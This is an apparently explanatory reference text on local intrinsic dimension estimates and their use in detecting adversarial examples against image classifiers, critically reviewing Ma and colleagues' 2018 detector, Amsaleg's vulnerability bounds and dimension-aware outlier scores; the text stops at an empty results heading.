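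This ceiling matters for images. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* tested local principal component analysis on 900-dimensional data in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The method was off by 891 on average, so its estimates must have been about 9. A second neighbour method, based on the shapes that small groups of neighbours form, was off by 825. The comparison did not include maximum likelihood, which has no such ceiling, but at a dimension of 900, even an ideal neighbourhood of 20 points would give it a standard deviation of about 200. Results like these are one reason researchers have turned to estimates from generative models.

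### Why averaging works for a dataset but not for one input

Noise of this size matters much less for the dimension of a whole dataset. Ong and colleagues' method, for example, can work with only two neighbours per point. It takes the ratio of the two distances, applies the logarithm twice, and reverses the sign. When the data are locally uniform, the result has an average of ln *m* + 0.577, where *m* is the dimension. At a single point, its standard deviation is 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in the dimension, so a true dimension of 10 could easily be estimated as 3 or 36. Averaging over 2,500 points reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, or 3% of the dimension, if we ignore that nearby points share neighbours. The method works on a smooth manifold for any bounded density that stays above some positive minimum.

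*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that the maximum likelihood estimate for a whole dataset is the harmonic mean of the local estimates, which means averaging the logarithms first and inverting once at the end. With Levina and Bickel's divisor, this removes the bias from taking inverses. The ordinary mean keeps that bias however many points there are, but some papers still use it, including *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026).

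Individual LID estimates can be imprecise even when their average is precise. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) estimated the LID at 200,000 places in the United States, using embeddings that a model had computed from satellite data, and mapped the individual values. The neighbourhoods ranged from 5 to 100 points. With 20 neighbours, the estimates would have a standard deviation of more than a fifth of their average even if the true dimension were the same everywhere. A map of them would then show high and low values that came only from noise, and no one can tell from a single estimate whether a high value is real.

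*Smoothing* applies averaging to a single input as well, by replacing its estimate with the mean of the estimates at its neighbours. In the bagging experiments, this reduced the mean squared error on the 20-dimensional cube from 29.9 to 8.3. But every point of that cube has the same dimension, as in all but one of the 19 datasets, so averaging over neighbours carried little risk. If an input has an unusual dimension, smoothing mixes its estimate with ordinary ones. For a new input outside the reference data, the mean in these experiments included only the neighbours' estimates, not the input's own.

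*Bagging* keeps the input at the centre. It draws several random subsamples, or bags, computes an estimate for the input in each, and averages them. If *V* is the variance of the estimate from one bag, *ρ* the correlation between the estimates from two bags, and *B* the number of bags, the variance of the average is

*V* × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*B*)

Adding bags shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance can't fall below *ρV*. All the bags come from the same data and therefore share some of its random variation near the input. Smaller bags overlap less, which lowers *ρ*, but their neighbours are farther away. On the cube, the best setting used ten bags of about 150 points with seven neighbours each. The seventh neighbour in such a bag is about as far away as the 119th in the full dataset. The mean squared error fell from 29.9 to 13.1. Surprisingly, the bias fell too, probably because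 the formula's upward bias at *k* = 7 cancelled part of the downward bias from the faces of the cube.

Small bags have been suggested for applications that only need to rank inputs, since a bias that affects all inputs alike doesn't change the ranking. This suits a detector only if clean and bad inputs have the same bias, which is doubtful when the bad ones lie in unusual regions. Without that assumption, the detector needs more data around each input. Halving the noise without widening the neighbourhood takes four times as many reference points.

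## What a high value means: more dimensions or a point off the manifold

An altered input can get a high LID estimate because it lies in a region with more dimensions than the data, as Ma and colleagues expected of adversarial inputs. It can also get one because it has moved away from the data, even with no extra dimensions nearby. More reference data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show which of these caused the high value.

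### The argument from extra dimensions

Ma and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. A clean input lies on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all inputs, and its LID is the dimension of that surface.
2. An attack can change every coordinate, so it can move the input in many more directions than the surface has. The altered input is therefore very likely to end up off the surface, though close to it.
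3. The altered input now lies in an adversarial region, a connected region where every point fools the classifier in a similar way. Its LID is the dimension of that region, which is far higher than that of the surface.
4. An estimate from the input's nearest neighbours reveals this higher dimension.

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. Adversarial attacks plausibly move inputs off this surface, but so does random noise. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If these photographs lie on a 30-dimensional surface, a random change typically has 99.5% of its length perpendicular to the surface. Leaving the surface therefore can't explain why adversarial inputs should differ from noisy ones.

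A more basic problem is that the claim about the adversarial region does not hold under Ma and colleagues' definition of LID, which is relative to the clean data. If those data lie exactly on the surface, a point off the surface has no LID. If they are slightly noisy in every direction, all points have the same LID. Either way, the adversarial input does not have a higher LID than the clean one.

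The estimate also cannot measure the dimension of the adversarial region. Ma and colleagues' algorithm measures the distances from clean, noisy and adversarial images to the same minibatch of clean images, so no adversarial image ever counts as a neighbour. The distances would be the same whether the region had three dimensions or 3,000. Measuring its dimension would take many samples from the region itself.

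Ma and colleagues give another reason to expect a high estimate. They suggest that an adversarial input's neighbours come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. They argue that the input would probably not be adversarial if most of its neighbours came from the original surface.

The suggestion doesn't work for small changes measured in pixels. Their most effective attack, Opt, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it moved CIFAR-10 images an average distance of 0.37, while two random images from the set are roughly 20 apart. No distance to a neighbour can change by more than the length of the move, so the image keeps nearly the same neighbours. The suggestion is more plausible in the later layers of a network, where a small change to the pixels can move an image a long way.

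### Height alone raises the value

The following calculation is this reference's own, not Ma and colleagues'. Suppose the data are uniform on a flat *m*-dimensional surface, and place a point at height *h* above it. The part of the surface within distance *r* of the point is a ball of radius √(*r*² − *h*²), by Pythagoras. For *r* greater than *h*, this gives

*F*(*r*) = *c*(*r*² − *h*²)^(*m*/2)

for some constant *c*. Putting this into the formula ID(*r*) = *rF*′(*r*)/*F*(*r*) gives

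ID(*r*) = *m* *r*² / (*r*² − *h*²)

This is greater than *m* at every radius where it is defined. ID(*r*) is close to *m* when *r* is much larger than the height *h*, and grows without limit as *r* shrinks towards *h*.

For a plane (*m* = 2), the neighbour estimate has a simple form. Let *w* be the distance to the farthest neighbour. The squared distances to the neighbours are then spread evenly between *h*² and *w*², so the expected value of ln(*w*/*r*) is

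1/2 − *h*² ln(*w*/*h*) / (*w*² − *h*²)

The estimate is the inverse of this number, leaving aside the bias from having few neighbours.

| Distance to the farthest neighbour | ID(*r*) at that distance | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10*h* | 2.02 | 2.10 |
| 2*h* | 2.67 | 3.7 |
| 1.41*h* | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 1.1*h* | 11.5 | 21.7 |

The estimate is higher than ID(*r*) at the farthest neighbour because it also reflects the closer neighbours, where ID(*r*) is larger. The data have two dimensions in every row. The plane and the point fit into three-dimensional space, so a value of 21.7 can't be the dimension of any region there. The value is that high because all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance from the point.

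If this explanation is right, the estimate should settle at *m* as the reference data grow when the point is on the surface, but keep rising when the point is above it. The rise occurs because more data bring the distance to the farthest neighbour closer to *h*. Over a plane, the estimate eventually doubles each time the amount of data doubles. The rise is much slower over a surface of higher dimension. With *m* = 20, ten times as much data eventually raises the estimate by only about a quarter.

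Height also has less effect on a surface of high dimension, because the neighbours are farther away. When *m* is 20 and the farthest neighbour is at distance 2*h*, ID(*r*) is 26.7, a third above the true dimension. A single estimate from 20 neighbours has a random error of about 22%.

The idea behind the calculation predates Ma and colleagues' 2018 paper. Von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, explained that an outlier near a cluster has a high value because many cluster members lie at similar distances from it. They placed data on three lines and two planes in three-dimensional space and added scattered noise points. Estimates for points on the lines and planes were close to the true dimensions, while most noise points had much higher estimates. Houle also co-wrote the 2018 paper, which instead attributes high values to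 the dimension of the adversarial region. Weerasinghe and colleagues later derived bounds on the LID of a perturbed point, and their lower bound rises with the size of the perturbation.

### Evidence that LID is more than distance

A high LID estimate reflects more than distance from neighbours, so a simpler measure of average distance could not replace it. In an example drawn by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial point have LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36 respectively, although both are an average of 0.19 from their neighbours.

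If the neighbours' distances follow a power law with exponent 1.53, this average implies that they range from near zero to about 0.31. With an exponent of 4.36, most of the distances fall in a narrower band that ends at about 0.23.

A gap around the point can produce such a band of distances without any extra dimensions. If a point lies about 0.16 from a straight line of evenly spaced data, its neighbours within about 0.24 have an average distance of 0.19. The expected estimate is then about 4.4, although the data are one-dimensional. The example therefore does not show that the adversarial point has more dimensions around it.

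Ma and colleagues' comparison with random noise is stronger evidence because it uses real attacks. They took 100 random CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and made two versions of each, one adversarial and one with random noise as large as the adversarial change. They then estimated LID at the softmax layer, the last layer, which turns the network's scores into one probability per class. The adversarial images had clearly higher estimates than the clean ones, while the curves for clean and noisy images overlapped. Photographed house numbers gave the same result at the same layer, and handwritten digits gave a similar one at the layer before it.

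So the size of the change in pixels can't be what raises the estimate. This is a problem for the argument from extra dimensions, since noise also changes every coordinate and moves the image off the surface. Where the gap appears is also a problem for it. In the CIFAR-10 network, the adversarial images became distinguishable only in the dense layers near the end, and the gap was widest at the softmax layer. The estimates did not separate the two groups in pixel space, where the attack can change 3,072 coordinates. The softmax layer has only ten coordinates, which must add up to 1, so no region in it has more than nine dimensions.

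The height explanation better fits the differences between layers. If the farthest neighbour in pixel space is 10 away, a height of 0.37 raises ID(*r*) by only 0.14%. An attack's direction is chosen to change the network's output, so it can move the image much farther in the late layers than noise of the same size. The adversarial image may then be far from the clean data in those layers, while the noisy image stays near its starting point.

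Ma and colleagues matched the noise to the attack by its size in pixels, so their comparison rules out explaining the adversarial images' higher estimates by distance in pixel space, but not by distance in each layer. Testing distance in a layer would require noise that moves an image as far in that layer as the attack does. If the adversarial images still had higher estimates than the noisy ones, the direction of movement would matter as well as the distance from the data.

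### A point between two classes

The softmax layer usually gives a clean image a probability near 1 for one class, which puts its output near one of the ten corners of the probability simplex. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the output between two corners.

Another calculation made for this reference shows how much this could matter. Suppose a minibatch contains ten images at each of the ten corners, and the estimate uses 20 neighbours. A clean input with probabilities of 99% for its own class and 1% for another is very close to ten of its neighbours and far from the other ten, so its estimate is 0.44. An adversarial input with 60% for the wrong class and 40% for the right one is at distances of 0.57 and 0.85 from the two nearest groups of ten. These distances are much more alike, so its estimate is 4.9. If the attack continues until the wrong class has 99%, the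 estimate falls to the clean input's value of 0.44.

This would explain why noisy images look normal, since noise rarely changes the classifier's answer and the image stays in its corner. It would also mean that high-confidence adversarial examples should be hard to tell from clean inputs by their softmax-layer LID. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the confidence of adversarial examples and reported limits on what LID can characterize. They also found LID ineffective when the examples were made with a different network. This second result is hard to explain if the high dimension belongs to the altered image itself, because the image's position in pixel space doesn't depend on which network the attacker used. But examples made on one network don't always fool another, and those that don't may behave like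 noisy images.

If a point's neighbours come from two surfaces, ID(*r*) is only a weighted average of the two surfaces' values, as with the line crossing a plane. Being between classes is therefore not the same as having more dimensions, contrary to what Ma and colleagues' point about several surfaces would suggest. For a point midway between two parallel planes, at height *h* from each, the second plane doubles *F*(*r*) at every radius, but the factor of 2 cancels and ID(*r*) stays the same. The value is high because the point is off both planes, regardless of how many dimensions they span together.

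Von Brünken and colleagues' experiments suggest that a position between groups is not a reliable source of high values either. They built four datasets with known outliers, three of which have outliers that mix material from different groups:

- One dataset contains music made by joining segments of recordings. The inliers use recordings from one group, and the outliers combine different groups. Their dimension estimates overlapped considerably.
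- In a dataset of Amazon reviews, each inlier is a weighted average of two reviews by the same person, while each outlier averages reviews by two different people. The estimates mostly ran from 10 to 20, with an even stronger overlap.
- A dataset of Reuters news articles joins five language versions of one article for each inlier, and articles on five different topics for each outlier. Here a score based on dimension found 581 of 720 outliers among its top 720 results, with an AUC of 99.67%. It needed 5,000 neighbours for each estimate.

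The fourth dataset contains images of 1,000 objects, each photographed from 72 angles. Its outliers are photographs of the same objects under very different lighting. The estimates were typically below 5 for inliers and between 10 and 20 for outliers. These outliers don't combine two objects, so the wide gap fits the off-manifold explanation better. However, none of the outliers came from an attack, and the measurements used features of the data instead of a classifier's layers.

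BIM-b, one of Ma and colleagues' attacks, also doesn't fit the idea that high values come only from a position between classes. It takes 50 steps whether or not the image already fools the classifier, so it probably pushes images well past the boundary between classes, where they should look clean at the softmax layer. Ma and colleagues' detector, which combines estimates from all layers, still separated them almost perfectly from normal and noisy images. BIM-b changed CIFAR-10 images about nine times as much as Opt did (3.39 against 0.37), so these images may have moved far from the clean data in other layers, but this is a guess without estimates for each layer under this attack.

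### LID as a measure of outlierness

If a high value can mean that a point is away from the data, LID should be useful for finding outliers in general. Von Brünken and colleagues based an outlier score, IDOS, on the local outlier factor, a standard method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. IDOS replaces density with estimated dimension. It multiplies the point's own LID estimate by the average of 1/LID over the neighbours. A point with an estimate of 10 scores 1 if its neighbours also have estimates of 10, and 2 if they all have estimates of 5.

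Comparing a point's LID with that of its neighbours matters because a high LID can be normal. An ordinary point in a ten-dimensional cluster has an LID of 10. A fixed threshold of 8 would flag that whole cluster but miss an outlier with an estimated LID of 6 near a two-dimensional cluster, where the normal value is 2.

IDOS did well on the music, review and news datasets, but a method based on angles did better on the object photographs, even though the gap in dimension was so clear there. Von Brünken and colleagues attribute this to the small clusters. There are only 72 photographs of each object, so a larger neighbourhood soon includes images of other objects, and a smaller one gives a noisy estimate.

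Later work also used LID without comparing a point's value with those of its neighbours. The *LID* class in ELKI, an open-source data-mining toolkit, uses intrinsic dimension directly to detect outliers and credits a 2018 paper by Houle, Schubert and Zimek. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* cites the same paper as empirical evidence that outlierness tends to go with high LID. This correlation across datasets doesn't mean that every point with a high LID is an outlier.

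The DAO score from *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) compares densities and corrects the comparison using the LIDs of the point's neighbours. It doesn't use the point's own LID, so it avoids the problem that an off-manifold point has no LID. The neighbours lie in the data, where the LID normally exists.

To see how the correction works, let *R* be the distance from the point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and let *s* be the same distance measured from one of its neighbours. In a dataset of *n* points, each of these two balls holds a probability of about *k*/*n*. A fair comparison of densities needs balls of the same size, so the method asks how much probability the neighbour's ball would hold if its radius were *R* instead of *s*. By the representation theorem, the probability would change by a factor of about

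(*R*/*s*)^LID

where the exponent is the neighbour's LID. DAO is the average of this factor over the *k* neighbours, and values well above 1 indicate an outlier.

The simplified form of the local outlier factor uses the ratio *R*/*s* without an exponent, which in effect assumes that every neighbour has an LID of 1. If *R* is twice *s*, the simplified method gives a score of 2 whatever the dimension, while DAO gives 4 where the data are two-dimensional and 1,024 where they are ten-dimensional. A point that is twice as isolated as its neighbours is much more unusual in ten dimensions than in two, because distances normally vary less there.

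The paper's experiments tested the correction on 480 synthetic datasets, each with two clusters in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster always had 8 dimensions, and the other had between 2 and 32. When both had 8, DAO performed about as well as the simplified method, the full local outlier factor and a ranking by distance to the *k*-th neighbour. As the difference in dimension grew, the other three methods got worse but DAO did not. The distance ranking declined most, losing almost one percentage point of AUC relative to DAO for each dimension of difference. It tended to rank points from the cluster with more dimensions highly, whether or not they were outliers in that cluster.

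DAO also had the best average rank on 393 real datasets. Its advantage was generally larger on datasets whose LID estimates varied more, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.34 for its advantage over the simplified method and 0.14 for its advantage over ranking by distance. All the AUCs are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from many neighbourhood sizes. The comparison also left out IDOS and rankings by a point's own LID, so it supports using LID to correct density but doesn't show how well a high LID alone identifies an outlier.

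DAO's results depended heavily on the choice of estimator. It worked well with maximum likelihood, but with estimates from a neural network trained to model the density, it did worse than the simplified method on some of the synthetic datasets. The paper suggests that such a network learns mostly from the inliers, which are the great majority, and so estimates poorly in the sparse regions around outliers.

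## Does high dimension make a classifier easier to fool

Researchers claim that a smaller change is enough to fool a classifier when the clean input has high LID. Separately, they claim that altering an input to fool a classifier raises its LID. A detector depends only on the second claim, so it could work even if clean inputs of high and low LID were equally easy to fool.

Papers often conflate the claims. *GradID*, for example, cites both a theorem on how small a successful change can be and Ma and colleagues' LID measurements of altered images as a "theoretical justification for ID's role in robustness". If attacks succeeded mostly on inputs that already had high LID, successful adversarial examples would have high LIDs even if the attacks hadn't raised them. This effect can't explain Ma and colleagues' measurements, because they compared clean and altered versions of the same images.

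### Reordering the neighbours

The theorem about clean inputs comes from *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016; published as a workshop paper in 2017). It concerns a classifier that gives an input *x* the label of its single nearest training point. An attacker can fool this classifier by picking a training point *z* with a different label and moving *x* straight towards it until *z* becomes the nearest neighbour and the label changes. The theorem gives the fraction *δ* of the distance from *x* to *z* that the attacker has to cover.

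The theorem uses ranks in expectation, not ranks in one particular sample. The target *z* is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *x* in this sense if, on average, *k* of the *n* sample points fall within its distance from *x*. Suppose the LID exists around *x* and changes continuously there, and let *δ* be less than 1/2. If

*δ* > 1 − (2*k*)^(−2/LID)

then, for all large enough *n*, *z* is the nearest neighbour of the moved point in expectation.

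With *k* = 100, the attacker has to cover 41% of the distance at an LID of 20, 19% at 50, and 10% at 100. For large LIDs the bound is close to 2 ln(2*k*)/LID, so doubling the LID roughly halves the step. The rank *k* matters much less because the bound depends only on its logarithm. The theorem is uninformative when the bound exceeds 1/2, which happens below an LID of about 15 for *k* = 100 and about 22 for *k* = 1,000.

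The sample size *n* does not appear in the bound, but more data brings the *k*-th neighbour closer, so the absolute length of the step shrinks to zero at any LID. The theorem applies only when *n* is "large enough", and the amount of data required increases with LID.

### Why the bound holds

The proof bounds the probability near the moved point, *y*, using two balls whose contents are known:

1. Let *v* be the distance from *x* to *z*. After the move, *z* is (1 − *δ*)*v* away from *y*. It is the nearest neighbour in expectation if the ball around *y* with that radius holds a probability of at most 1/*n*.
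2. Draw a ball around *x* with a radius *u* just large enough to hold a probability of 1/(2*n*), and another around *z*, with radius *w*, that holds the same. Together they hold at most 1/*n*, so it is enough to show that the ball around *y* fits inside their union.
3. Trigonometry shows that it fits if *δ* is at least (*v*² − *u*²)/(*v*² − *u*² + *w*²).
4. The ball of radius *v* around *x* holds *k*/*n*, so the one of radius *u* holds a share 1/(2*k*) of that. By the representation theorem, *u*/*v* is close to (2*k*)^(−1/LID) when *n* is large. Call this number *s*. Because LID changes continuously, *w*/*v* is close to *s* too.
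5. Dividing the fraction in step 3 by *v*² on top and bottom turns it into (1 − *s*²)/(1 − *s*² + *s*²), which is 1 − *s*², the bound in the theorem.

With *k* = 100 and an LID of 50, *s* is 0.90. Each of the two balls has a radius of 90% of the distance between *x* and *z* but contains only half a data point on average. The balls are this empty because nearly all neighbours in high dimensions lie at about the same distance. A short step towards one of them therefore makes it the nearest.

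The continuity assumption, read literally, requires the LID to be defined at every point near *x*, which rules out data lying exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold. But the proof uses the LID only at *x* and at the targets, so it should still work if those points lie on the manifold and *y* does not.

### Experiments on neighbour ranks

Amsaleg and colleagues first tested the prediction on normally distributed data in 2 to 1,000 dimensions, with samples of ten thousand to a billion points. For each of 100 query points, they recorded the smallest step that turned its 1,000th neighbour into its nearest. The average step fell as the dimension rose and as the sample grew. Up to a dimension of about 100, it was mostly below the theoretical bound. This is expected, because a step as large as the bound is sufficient, but a smaller one may be too. At higher dimensions the average step was above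 the bound, which the paper attributes to samples that were still too small.

The paper counts the agreement at low and moderate dimensions as direct support. But with *k* = 1,000, the theorem applies only above about 22 dimensions, and 50 is the only tested dimension below 100 that meets this condition.

On real data, the bound held most clearly for a billion image descriptors with 128 coordinates each, where only 22 of 10,000 queries needed a larger step than the bound. The other tests used neural-network features of ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs) and of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In these tests, many queries needed a larger step than the bound, but the required step still fell as the estimated LID rose.

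Part of this trend follows from how LID is calculated. When a query's neighbours are all at similar distances, its LID estimate is high and a short step is enough to reorder the neighbours. The plots show that the formula describes neighbour distances reasonably well, but they are not independent evidence about attacks.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extended the theory from classification to search, where an attacker may want to move an item up or down a ranking. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, restates the main bound. To move a data point from rank *kₓ* to a better rank *kₜ* in a query's list of neighbours, the attacker has to cover about

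1 − (*kₜ*/*kₓ*)^(1/LID)

of its distance from the query. This follows directly from the power law. The ball that reaches the better rank holds *kₜ*/*kₓ* of the probability in the larger one, so the ratio of their radii is that fraction to the power 1/LID.

Furon, who co-wrote both papers with Amsaleg, found that the journal version is wrong to state that any step larger than the formula gives is sure to succeed, because neighbour distances vary from sample to sample. Furon derived the distribution of the required step from the Beta distribution that governs ratios of these distances. For a move from rank 100 to rank 1 at an LID of 50, the formula gives a step of 8.8%. By Furon's distribution, a step of that size succeeds only about 37% of the time, and a 95% success rate requires a step of about 14%. Even with this correction, the required step shrinks as LID rises.

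Furon's model fitted six large datasets closely, except where a query had a few exceptionally close matches, such as near-duplicates. In those cases, an attacker has to move a point much farther than the model predicts to rank it above those matches.

### From neighbour ranks to deep networks

Reordering neighbours changes a label only if the new nearest neighbour belongs to another class. The theorem keeps *k* fixed while the sample grows, so the target gets arbitrarily close to *x*. If there is a gap between the classes, all *k* neighbours eventually have the same label as *x*, and reordering them cannot fool the classifier. Amsaleg and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is inevitable as data grow in size and dimension, "regardless of the nature of the data". The theorem supports this for rankings, but the same conclusion about labels also requires points of different classes to lie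 close together.

The paper only conjectures that the trend holds for deep networks, which don't classify by nearest neighbours. Its reasoning is that one might transform their inputs into a space where a looser version of the argument works, but the paper leaves the details open.

The theorem is more relevant to methods that search for neighbours among a network's activations, but even there it does little to establish how much an attacker must change the image. Furon points out that there may be no image with the activations the attacker wants. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor *C*, moving the activations by some distance requires changing the image by at least that distance divided by *C*. This is only a lower limit on the change needed, and proving that the network is vulnerable would require an upper limit.

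Real attacks also need much smaller changes than the theorem predicts. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has an LID of 20 in pixel space and the target is 10 away, about half the distance between two random images. With *k* = 100, the theorem requires a change of 4.1. The most effective attack in Ma and colleagues' study fooled a network with an average change of 0.37, about a tenth of that. Most of deep networks' weakness to these attacks must therefore have another cause.

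### Which dimension matters for networks

Research since 2024 has linked the weakness of networks to several kinds of dimension, and the results don't all point the same way.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the ambient dimension while largely preserving what the images show. Across network architectures, the distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell as resolution rose. Attacks aimed at a wrong label chosen in advance needed only slightly more distortion, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose. The paper's theory measures distortion as mean squared error per pixel, so a change of fixed total length counts as smaller in an image with more pixels. The trend therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

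A popular explanation for such results is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds half the probability. If inputs are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues implies that a change of length 1 can alter the label of at least 99.3% of the inputs in that class. This change is small compared with the distance between two random points, which is about 23 in a cube with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image.

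But the bound weakens in proportion to a class's maximum density, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the cube occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The classes therefore become so dense that the theorem guarantees nothing. Attacks got easier anyway, and the paper leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible. How a network is trained seems to matter. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes work in which penalizing large gradients during training reduced the effect of input dimension on vulnerability.

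*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) proves that a larger gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension makes a two-layer network more vulnerable to changes that leave the data manifold, although it doesn't hurt accuracy on ordinary data. This may be because gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, the weights keep their random starting values in the directions perpendicular to it, unless something else shrinks them. An attacker can use those directions to change the output.

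With the number of pixels fixed, this result implies that data of lower intrinsic dimension make a network easier to fool, which is the opposite of Amsaleg and colleagues' trend. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different classifiers and different attacks. Amsaleg and colleagues' attack moves the input towards another data point, while this one moves it off the manifold. Still, the result means that high intrinsic dimension doesn't always make classifiers vulnerable.

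In 2025, *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* used a similar distinction to explain why training on adversarial examples helps some networks more than others. Its premise is that off-manifold examples improve robustness, while on-manifold examples improve accuracy on new data. Vision models have low intrinsic dimension in their early layers, which makes their adversarial examples more likely to lie off the manifold. According to the paper, this is why adversarial training makes vision models more robust but less accurate on ordinary images.

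Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of inputs to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passed 90%. One of their measures, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary, giving less weight to directions with little variation. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class.

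One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the set of inputs a classifier assigns to a class extends in nearly every direction, so it comes close to every image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, each direction it lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, as the explanation predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets of much higher dimension than the natural images.

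This dimension is different from LID. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any input with confidence above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above 90%. Points spread uniformly over the set of all such inputs therefore have an LID of 3,072 at every interior point, whether the network is robust or fragile. Networks differ in the overall shape of this set, or of the samples taken from it.

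The sampling method may also produce some of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny adjustment turns noise into an image it confidently labels "cat", and the samples stay almost as varied as the noise. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which can make the samples more alike. Robust networks are also usually only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects more extreme inputs for them than for standard networks. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect a network's robustness rather than cause it.

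### Does changing an input raise its LID?

Amsaleg and colleagues' theorem says nothing about the LID of the moved point. Weerasinghe and colleagues addressed that question with bounds on the LID of a perturbed point. Their Theorem 2 involves an original point *a*, its perturbed version *b* and a reference point *c*. It expresses the length of the move from *a* to *b* as a multiple of the distance between *a* and *c*. Apart from correction terms, the bound on the LID of *b* has the form of a growth rate between two radii,

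ln(*F*(*r*₂)/*F*(*r*₁)) / ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)

which is the formula that gives the dimension of a solid ball, with probabilities in place of volumes.

The paper concludes that larger perturbations produce larger LIDs. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the bound is a ratio of two logarithms and both shrink as the perturbation grows. If the numerator falls from 4 to 2 while the denominator falls from 1 to 0.4, the bound rises from 4 to 5. If the denominator falls only to 0.6, the bound drops to 3.3. Whether the bound rises or falls depends on the data. In the interior of a uniform *m*-dimensional cloud, for example, the growth rate is *m* both before and after a move, provided the balls stay inside the cloud.

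The evidence for an increase therefore comes mostly from plots. They cover 50 query points, samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points, and perturbations of up to 2.5 times the distance to the reference point. The calculation is numerically unstable near zero, where small attacks on pixels fall. For example, if the reference image is at a distance of 10, moving an image by 0.37 is a perturbation of 0.037 on this scale. A perturbation of 2.5 would move it by 25, which is farther than the typical distance between two unrelated images. The plots are more relevant to a network's late layers, where attacks can move images much farther.

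The theorem also assumes that *b* has an LID. An off-manifold point has none, so the theorem does not cover the main case it is supposed to explain. The LID estimate computed from such a point's neighbours can still rise.

If inputs of high LID need smaller changes, as in Amsaleg and colleagues' trend, their estimates also rise less. A detector that relies on this rise would then have more trouble catching attacks on them. With *k* = 100, the theorem's step is 41% of the distance to the target at an LID of 20, and 10% at an LID of 100. If an attack moves the input that far straight off the manifold, and the farthest neighbour is then as far away as the target was, ID(*r*) at that neighbour rises by about 20% at an LID of 20, but by only 1% at an LID of 100. Both rises are smaller than the random error of an estimate from 20 neighbours.

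## The 2018 detector and the evidence for it

Ma and colleagues presented their detector in a talk at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It estimates LID at every layer of a network and learns how much weight to give each estimate. Combining several estimates may reveal a rise in LID that is too small to show up in one.

### From a batch of images to a detector

Algorithm 1 in the paper describes the training. It starts from batches of 100 clean images that the classifier labels correctly, and processes each batch as follows:

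1. Attack every image, which gives 100 adversarial images.
2. Add random noise to every clean image, which gives 100 noisy images. The noise is as large as the attack's change to the same image.
3. Run all 300 images through the network and record their activations at each layer.
4. At each layer, measure the distances from each of the 300 images to the 100 clean ones, and put the *k* smallest into the maximum-likelihood formula.
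5. Collect each image's estimates into a vector with one entry per layer. Label the adversarial vectors positive and the clean and noisy ones negative.

After the last batch, the algorithm fits a logistic regression to all the vectors. The regression multiplies each estimate by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the image is adversarial.

Ma and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to just under 100 and kept the one with the highest AUC on the training images, averaged over all attacks. This was 20 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 30 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable with batches this small, but argue that the learning step more than compensates. Batches of 1,000 gave a higher peak AUC.

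For CIFAR-10 the vector has 26 entries, because the paper counts every operation as a layer, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. The code released by Ma (2018, *lid adversarial subspace detection*) runs the network with dropout off, so each dropout layer repeats the output of the layer before it and some entries are duplicates.

This procedure doesn't require adversarial images to have higher LIDs. The regression can give any layer a negative weight and will use whatever pattern separates the two groups, so a good result doesn't prove that adversarial regions have more dimensions.

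Noisy images count as negatives because a network should cope with random noise, so flagging a noisy input would be a false alarm. Ma and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on detectors. Their test sets contain equal numbers of clean and noisy images, so the reported AUC is the average of the AUC against clean images and the AUC against noisy ones. A detector that recognizes every altered image but can't tell an attack from noise gets an AUC of 75%.

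### Results against five attacks

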